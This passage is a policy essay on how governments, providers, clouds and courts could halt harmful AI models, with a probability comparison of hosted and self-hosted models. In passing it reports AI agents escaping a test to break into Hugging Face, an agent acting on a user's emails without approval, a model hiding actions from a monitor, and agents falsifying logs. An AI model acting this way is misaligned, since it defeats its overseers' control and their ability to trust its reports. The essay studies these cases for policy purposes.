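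These companies therefore tend to learn of misuse from somebody else. A victim traces an attack to an internet address and complains to the cloud company, which matches the address to a customer and suspends the account. This can be quick once the right person reads the complaint, but by then the attack has started. Attackers can also hide their address by sending traffic through hacked computers. If they lose the account, they can rent machines from another company, perhaps in a country that ignores such complaints.

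### Download sites and licences

A download site such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model and how often people download it. If it requires downloaders to register, it also has the names they gave. It can take down a model's page in minutes. It can also block re-uploads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and rejecting any upload whose hash matches. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. Past takedowns made models harder to find but did not get rid of them, and an American order would not bind ModelScope, the download site that Alibaba runs in China.

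Licences can restrain some people whom a takedown doesn't affect, because they apply to copies that people have already saved. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes something like a recall clause, which reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse of the model remotely and to update it electronically, and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developer had no technical means of restricting or updating the model remotely, so the clause depends on users' cooperation.

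Under other licences, the developer gives up even the legal right to stop someone using the model. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably to anyone who keeps to its terms. Where a licence does forbid a use, the developer still has to find the offender and sue. A company with lawyers and a reputation will usually comply without being sued, but an anonymous criminal who is already breaking more serious laws is unlikely to.

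### Chip supply

Chipmakers and governments can influence who gets new AI chips. They normally cannot tell which model a chip is running, and they cannot take back a chip once it is sold. Control over supply therefore works slowly, by limiting how many copies of a large model people can run and how fast those copies run.

The US Commerce Department extended this control on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It aims to stop companies from renting access abroad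 to chips they may not import, according to the department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, and that information could also help investigators trace an attack. But whether the rule applies depends on who the customer is, so a gang from any other country can rent the same machines and run the same Chinese model on them.

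Companies can also get around supply controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that DeepSeek and others responded by making their models more efficient. More efficient models need less hardware to run, which makes them harder for a cloud company to cut off.

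A chipmaker could in theory gain much more power by building a remote off-switch into each chip. Such a switch would work on self-hosted models, since it would stop the machine whatever its owner wanted. It would also be a target for every hostile government and criminal group, and one mistake could stop hospitals and banks. Nvidia rejected the idea on these grounds in an August 2025 blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

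### Courts

A judge can order a known person to delete a model, or authorize the police to seize the machine it runs on. American judges have also let the FBI delete malicious programs from other people's computers, but investigators could detect those programs remotely. They may have no way to find a private copy of a model, which would leave them without a location to name in a warrant.

Courts can also stop a government from restricting models. In the United States, this may depend on whether publishing weights is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The nearest precedent is inconclusive. In 1999, a federal appeals panel agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that the source code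 of an encryption program was speech and that the government's licensing rules unlawfully restrained its publication. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, because people can read source code and exchange ideas through it. But a developer could still sue over a publication ban. If a judge suspended the ban during the case, the developer could publish the weights that day, and a government win would come too late to prevent their release.

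### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, compares the bill with recalls of food, toys and cars, and with the command that erases a stolen iPhone. The iPhone comparison works well for hosted models, which their providers can still reach, but poorly for open-weight models, which the bill as drafted mostly leaves out.

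The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security require "covered entities" to keep certain abilities. They would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is a covered entity only if it meets all three of these conditions:

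- It operates the model, or a system that includes the model.
- It offers the model to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year.

Developing the model must also have taken computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

A developer that only publishes weights does not meet the first two conditions. A business that runs a downloaded model for its own staff does not meet the second, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. A hobbyist earns far less than $500 million, and the bill separately exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A large cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could be covered, but apparently only if that one model brings in $500 million a year. A shutdown order would then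 reach only the copies on that company's servers.

The revenue condition also creates a gap for hosted models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have applied to Anthropic's operation of Fable 5 until 2027, unless the department treated successive Claude models as one technology. That reading would leave out new models in their first months, when people know least about their dangers.

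In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a covered entity to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include loss of control, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

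The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as denied if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. This procedure is clearer than what Anthropic had in June, when Lieu thinks the government had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument".

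The bill probably would not have helped in either of the summer's main cases, though. The government acted in June because of a jailbreak, and nobody had reported an incident of the kind the bill lists. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began their July break-in during a test, using a model the company had not released. A regulator could argue that the testing exception ended once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the regulator would still have to explain how the bill applied to a model that OpenAI was not offering to anyone.

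The department would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would have to consider, among other factors, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could use these updates to extend the rules to developers that publish weights, or to exempt them.

Extending the rules would be awkward, because a developer cannot stop copies of a model on other people's machines. If the department required that ability, it would in effect forbid developers to publish such models. Congress ought to debate a change that large openly instead of letting the department make it by revising a definition. A narrower rule could apply to the weeks before publication, when the developer has the only copies and can stop them.

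At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it.

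### Blocking a model before release

Three other bills in Congress would let the government act earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

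For open weights, the power to block a release is much more useful than the power to halt a model afterwards. The SAFE AI Act would phase in its powers in the less useful order, letting the government issue emergency halting orders almost at once while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking this summer, so developers could publish several generations of them in those 18 months. None of the bills could directly stop Z.ai from publishing a model in Beijing, although the government could make it harder for American companies to host the model.

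In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to keep the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers had objected that nobody could shut down a model after publishing it, so legislators limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This compromise was sensible because it required developers to consider the risks while they could still act on them.

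SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. Somebody who rented ten accelerators to run a finished model would have used far too little computing for the rule to apply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it concentrated on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. California has since passed a different law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with laws in New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

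### The European Union's power of recall

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

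A provider of open weights could only partly comply with such a request, as the case of GLM-5.3 shows. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or its removal from service. That wording would probably protect a provider that did everything it could.

Cooley describes the Act as one of the few laws that treat open models differently. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, is exempt from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses one. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies its safety and security commitments to every provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed.

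The exemption could also leave the Commission with nobody to contact. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level do not. The authorities have more power over European businesses that use such models. If a company builds a dangerous product on an open-weight model, the national authorities can order it to withdraw the product, wherever the model came from.

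### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls work better on goods that pass through a port than on files that anybody can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of some closed models, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

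Just Security argues that export controls on published weights would make developers check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These would have to be things the government can still reach, such as unreleased weights, chips and data centres.

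The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports fears that the department would add Chinese developers for allegedly copying the abilities of American models, but it had not done so by mid-October. A listing would not stop their models from spreading, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for other reasons, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.3 model from Hugging Face nineteen months later.

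Sanctions might have more effect. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said they are "on the table", and there has also been talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either measure could pressure the cloud companies and download sites that most users depend on.

China's government has the most direct power over the developers of many leading open-weight models. It could order a company such as Z.ai to delay or cancel a release, which the American government cannot do. But neither China's government nor Z.ai can recall GLM-5.3, which is already released, so this power matters only for unreleased models.

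### The case for a ban, and the copies it would miss

Some people would go further and outlaw open-weight models that prove dangerous. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open weights but wants the government to test open and closed models alike. He argues that tests have no force unless the government can ban a model that fails. The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. According to *Responsibility follows control*, whose author firmly supports open weights, Amodei also supports mandatory testing for sufficiently capable open and closed models.

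MacCarthy accepts that a ban would not destroy every copy. He expects it to drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards. Governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some offenders still get them, and he sees no reason to treat models differently. Download sites and American cloud providers would have to enforce the ban.

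Opponents of a ban usually reply that it would stop only people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that criminals abroad would download them. US officials have conceded that they cannot realistically remove or block models people already run themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*.

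Plans for making a gun are a closer precedent than guns themselves. In May 2013 the State Department used export rules to make Defense Distributed, a Texas group, take down its files for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed online elsewhere. But a gun file is small and anyone with a suitable printer can use it, whereas the largest models need hardware that most people have to rent.

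The hardware requirements therefore support MacCarthy's view for the largest models. A US ban would take a 744-billion-weight model away from most Americans who use it, because they reach it through a host or a rented machine. Open Source For You cites Chinese models' 45% to 46% share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts, as a sign of how hard a ban would be, but American law can reach the hosts that operate in the United States. For a model that runs on one graphics card, a ban would do little beyond making the file harder to find.

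Foreign hosts are a harder problem, because they could keep selling access to a model that American clouds had dropped. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online fraud. He suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, so that Washington has something to offer in return. That might persuade a company like Alibaba, which has a large international business, but it would matter less to a developer that publishes weights for free and earns little from American customers.

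A ban would also hurt defenders. In July Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its own systems, and it could not lawfully have used a banned one. A ban might also make some misuse harder to notice. Criminals who use a hosted copy leave records that the host can check. If the host had to drop the model, the more capable criminals would move to private machines.

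## Comparing the two arrangements by type of harm

Hosting may be better for stopping one kind of harm and self-hosting for another. To compare them, let u be the chance that the user stops a harmful copy in time, c the chance that the provider does, and t the chance that an outside party, such as a cloud company or the police, does.

A hosted copy keeps doing harm only if the user and the provider both fail to stop it. If the two failures are independent, the chance that somebody stops the copy is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − c). A self-hosted copy has no provider, so t replaces c and the chance is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − t). Governments can halt hosted models too, but they do it by ordering the provider to act, so their influence counts towards c.

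If u is the same in both arrangements, hosting raises the chance of a halt by (1 − u)(c − t). The provider's switch therefore helps only if the provider is more likely to halt the model than outsiders would be, and it helps most when the user is least likely to act.

### Three kinds of harm

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

| Type of harm | Hosted: u | Hosted: c | Hosted: chance of a halt | Self-hosted: u | Self-hosted: t | Self-hosted: chance of a halt |
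|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Deliberate misuse | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm from the provider | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

In an accident, the user wants the AI to stop. Self-hosting users get a slightly higher u because they control everything the agent runs on, while a customer whose agent runs on the provider's servers may have only a button on a web page. Hosting still scores higher in the table because the provider may stop the agent if the user can't, but this holds only when c is above 0.55. A provider might reach that level when an agent starts attacking strangers' computers, but it would have been very unlikely to realise that Summer Yue wanted to keep her emails. If c were 0.1, the hosted figure would fall to 0.82, below the 0.91 for self-hosting.

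People who misuse a model on purpose don't want to stop it, so u is 0 and only c and t matter. A c of 0.7 may be too high, since Anthropic's bans often came after the thefts. But even a provider with a c of 0.4 would stop four times as many misusers as outsiders with a t of 0.1 would.

Sometimes the provider causes the harm, for example by releasing a bad update or using the model against its customers' interests. The table sets c at 0 for a provider that does not notice the problem or will not admit it, but c can be higher, as when OpenAI reversed its harmful GPT-4o update. Customers can stop using the model, but many will have nothing ready to replace it. If a regulator could make the provider act in half of these cases, the hosted figure would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, which is a good argument for a law like the AI Kill Switch Act.

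Self-hosting owners are well protected from a faulty update because they can refuse it and keep the old version. They are much less safe from faults already in the weights they downloaded. If they noticed only three in ten of those faults, their figure would be 0.37, hardly better than the hosted figure.

In the table, hosting leads by 0.60 on misuse and self-hosting leads by 0.61 on harm from the provider. Someone who expects misuse and provider harm to do equal damage would have almost no reason to prefer either arrangement, apart from hosting's small lead on accidents. Much of the public argument is about which of these two dangers is larger.

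### When misusers change models

In the 0.7 figure for misuse, people count as stopped once the provider closes their accounts. But some of them will move to an open-weight model that serves their purpose equally well, as an attacker who lost Fable 5 in June could have moved to GLM-5.2. If a share s of them do this, the hosted figure falls to 0.7(1 − s), or 0.35 when s is one half. That is slightly too low because outsiders would stop one in ten of those who moved, and counting them raises the figure to 0.385. Without this correction, hosting loses its whole advantage on misuse when about six in seven move.

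The size of s depends on what the misuser needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take. In September, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, but either kind was adequate for tasks of less than eight hours. A fraudster who wants phishing emails can therefore switch to an open model without losing anything, so s is close to 1. It is close to 0 for somebody who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have, at least until an open model catches up.

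By Mozilla's count, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. The trends cover only a short period, and one strong closed model could reopen the gap. Still, a government that relies on central control should at least plan for s to rise.

Open models also help honest customers leave a bad provider, which raises the hosted u of 0.3 in the table. Releasing a model's weights therefore weakens a provider's power over criminals while giving its customers more power over the provider. The developer that publishes the weights bears neither effect, but the release raises s for every competitor whose safeguards depended on there being no substitute.

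If s is one half, hosting's lead on misuse shrinks from 0.60 to 0.25. Leaving accidents aside, hosting would then be the better choice only if the potential damage from misuse were more than about 2.4 times that from harmful providers.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assume that the switches fail independently, but one cause can disable two of them. For example, an agent that falsifies its logs might fool both the user and the provider. If the failures in the accident case overlap as much as possible, the stronger switch stops everything the weaker one would have stopped. The result for both arrangements is then 0.9, the value for the stronger switch alone, and hosting no longer has an advantage.

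A central switch also fails for everybody at once. If a provider has a thousand customers, a c of 0.9 could mean that every incident harms a hundred of them, or that one incident in ten harms them all. The average number harmed is the same, but hospitals and banks would find the second case much harder to cope with.

A halt that comes too late may achieve nothing. OpenAI's chance of stopping its agents turned out to be very high over July as a whole, but 0 during the three days of the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders are usually even slower, especially if they need a court order.

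Severity changes what counts as success. Stopping nine out of ten fraudsters would be a great achievement for outsiders. But suppose ten groups each have a copy of a model that could help them start a pandemic. Even if outsiders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each group, their chance of stopping all ten would be only 35%.

Some damage happens before anybody acts, and better passwords or a backup can reduce damage without halting anything. To allow for this, let D be the damage a copy would do if nobody stopped it. The expected damage is D multiplied by the chance that every switch fails. People who agree about c, t and s can still disagree about D.

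### How reliable the provider is

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the industry's open letter on 24 July and commented that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Part of the case for this in the letter, which Microsoft published, is that c is lower than it seems. According to the letter, intruders can breach closed models, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and depending on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The warning came three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

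Nvidia profits when more organisations buy hardware to run models themselves. But OpenAI and Google, which sell leading closed models, also signed the letter, so commercial interest does not explain all the support for it.

The evidence that providers fail is strong, but it does not show that outsiders would do better against misuse, and the letter concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace. The letter also argues that many independent testers will find more faults and build better safeguards. Dario Amodei doubts this in the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, where he says it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. Both may be right about different faults. Outside testers can find a weakness that an owner wants to repair, which raises u in an accident, but finding it does not stop an owner who wants to exploit it.

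The letter's argument is strongest for harm caused by the provider. World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' API use of AI models in working products. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the letter, but if the figure is even roughly right, one bad decision at one provider could affect a large part of the economy.

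Ben Brooks develops this worry in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He fears a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies and cannot inspect or change it. He also points out that users who host a model themselves can ensure their data stays private instead of relying on a provider's promise. In an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica likewise questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

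Open weights would reduce this dependence without ending it. Brooks admits that leading models may cost so much that only a few rich companies can build them, and that those companies may publish their weights for a time and then stop. Their customers could keep the old model but would have to return to a provider for anything better. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Amodei called the choice between concentrated power and wide distribution through open models a false one. Regulation could in principle limit what a provider does with its power, though the June suspension is a reminder that governments can also misuse the provider's ability to halt a model.

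Elizabeth Seger, who directs technology policy at the British think tank Demos, resisted giving a general answer when an interviewer for the Carnegie Council asked her to weigh a lasting AI oligopoly against open access for bad actors. She said that "AI" covers too many different kinds of technology. The table supports her caution, since the answer changes even between two uses of the same model.

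### What users and outsiders can add

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, wants the law to strengthen every means of halting harmful AI, wherever it is. In *Responsibility follows control*, he argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The developer decides how to test a model and whether to release it. A download site can check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. A company that builds a product decides what the AI may do without asking, what the product records and whether users can undo the AI's actions.

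Buytaert used to want something like the American drug regulator for software. He changed his mind because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general AI model for almost anything. He now prefers the example of cars. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone.

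His rules for products would raise u in accidents. An approval button would have saved Yue's emails, and an undo function reduces D when the user acts too late. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly says in Hall's article that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions. None of this restrains a criminal who builds the system at home without those protections. Drivers' licences work partly because the police can see cars on the road, but they usually can't see a system running in someone's home.

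Brooks thinks others can fill much of that gap. Banks can block suspicious payments, social networks can remove fake content, security companies can repair flaws, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. They can stop the harm without stopping the model, so they raise t in a broader sense. The argument is persuasive for biology and fraud, where an attacker needs something besides the model. It is weaker for a computer break-in that takes an afternoon, or for fake sexual images that a teenager makes and shares privately.

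He accepts that this does not replace the provider, that filters and account bans measurably reduce risk, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model.

In *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Seger argues that people exaggerate how irreversible a release is. She accepts that nobody can delete the copies people have already saved. But she says that if Hugging Face and GitHub remove a model, most people will find it very hard to get, including those who want to make nude images of someone or harass a politician. For a small set of extreme risks, such as new pathogens, she agrees that a few determined people with a copy could be enough to cause the harm.

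Her argument shows why a single average for t can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten would-be misusers are casual and that takedowns stop 80% of them but only 5% of the determined ones. The average t is 0.725, slightly better than the provider's 0.7. But if the determined tenth would do 90% of the damage, takedowns prevent only 12.5% of it. Seger is probably right about most misusers, but the worry about irreversible releases is probably justified for the most dangerous ones.

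Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, is more sceptical of outside control. In July he noted in Tech Policy Press that Hugging Face already held two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, and that most of the leading open developers are beyond the US government's reach. He sees this as a reason to stop looking for a kill switch. Someone more worried about misuse could conclude instead that the time to act is before the next release.

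Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose raising t before release by publishing most models openly but letting only verified researchers download the most capable ones. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work like this. Other researchers could use the restricted models in a sandbox without getting the weights. Verification would keep out many people whose u is 0 and give the developer a list of holders in case of a recall.

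But one of those holders may leak the file, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Stricter security might make a leak less likely, but medical researchers may have stronger reasons to protect a database than someone who thinks AI should be free has to protect a model, because leaking a medical database also exposes patients.

### Whether a halt only moves the harm

Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert wants clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of sending people to another country or download site. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to do so eventually.

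Stoica doubts that American restrictions can pass the second test. He argues that once comparable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep those abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

This is good reasoning about one release, but it can fail when every developer uses it. Each can point to the others' models and say that holding back would achieve nothing, so open models keep getting more capable and nobody is responsible for the overall increase. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how this happens in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Anthropic judged that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but it shows why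 Özcan and colleagues' proposal needs shared thresholds. They add that without a common standard, the public can only take each developer's word that a release is safe.

Amodei's proposals would mostly keep s low. He wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Both would slow the Chinese developers who supply many of the substitutes. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models because those companies are not the users he fears. In the calculation, such a ban would restrict users who would have stopped a harmful copy anyway.

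Amodei's plan depends on how much time it gains. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI models are widely known, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat controls on AI. Amodei replies in effect that advanced chips are the physical bottleneck. Chips do limit who can train a leading model, but a single developer with enough of them can release one for everybody else to download.

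Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather improve the substitutes by having the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. He argues that America would negotiate with China more credibly if it had leading open models of its own. The funding could also give ordinary users safer models, but it would do less about misusers, who can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

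### Reducing the damage

Amodei's strongest argument for caution concerns D. He fears a weaponised virus that spreads long before a defence is ready. If D is that large, even a small chance that every switch fails is too high. The industry letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This is more convincing for hacking, where a defender can install a patch in days, than for a pandemic.

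Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central. They call it the most neglected defence. In the calculation, resilience lowers D whichever model the attacker uses.

Suppose, for example, that D, the damage misuse would do if nobody stopped it, is 100 units. With a t of 0.1, self-hosted models leave 90 units, while hosting leaves 65 if half the misusers switch models. If better defences halved D, self-hosting would leave 45 units, fewer than the 65 left by hosting without those defences. But if no misuser could switch, hosting alone would leave only 30. The case for putting resilience first therefore depends heavily on s, the share of misusers who switch, being high. A country that could afford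 both hosting and better defences would do better with both.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that programs which find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, because 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

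They also worry about how heavy restrictions would affect government. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, a month after they wrote this, had all three features.

The main weakness of resilience is that it requires many people to act. A provider can act alone, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires funding from legislators and cooperation from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American governments have done too little and are poor at this kind of task. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* attributes some of the shortfall to government and industry's focus on restricting access. Defences do not lower D until they are built, so restrictions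 on the most dangerous models may still be worthwhile in the meantime.

Özcan and colleagues want to combine graded release with resilience. In a later submission, the Centre for Future Generations adds that Europe should direct part of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European open-weight developers. It warns that a resilient Europe would otherwise still depend on foreign companies, and that a single serious misuse could discredit open models altogether.

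### What to prove before a release

Brooks, Buytaert, Amodei and Özcan's group all accept some testing before release. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory and thinks China might agree, since China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Brooks would accept outside evaluations if necessary, with the results sent to government institutes and the decision to publish explained in writing.

These writers differ mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. In AI Frontiers, Brooks argues for allowing release unless there is solid evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Buytaert also favors openness by default and would block a release only to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to offer credible evidence that it can control the risks. Amodei says the tests should settle how risky open models are, but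 that doesn't determine whether to release a model when the results are unclear.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim was already disputed, and for hacking it is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. His rule could also act too late, because the evidence he wants may appear only after release. Under the rule that Özcan and colleagues propose, a strict regulator could instead block every capable model, because no test can prove that a model is safe. They accept that most of the world might never get access to some capable models.

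A sensible standard would vary with D and s. If a model could help cause mass deaths and no open model is nearly as capable, the developer should have to meet a high burden of proof before publishing the weights. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set protects few people from misuse and leaves customers more dependent on their providers.
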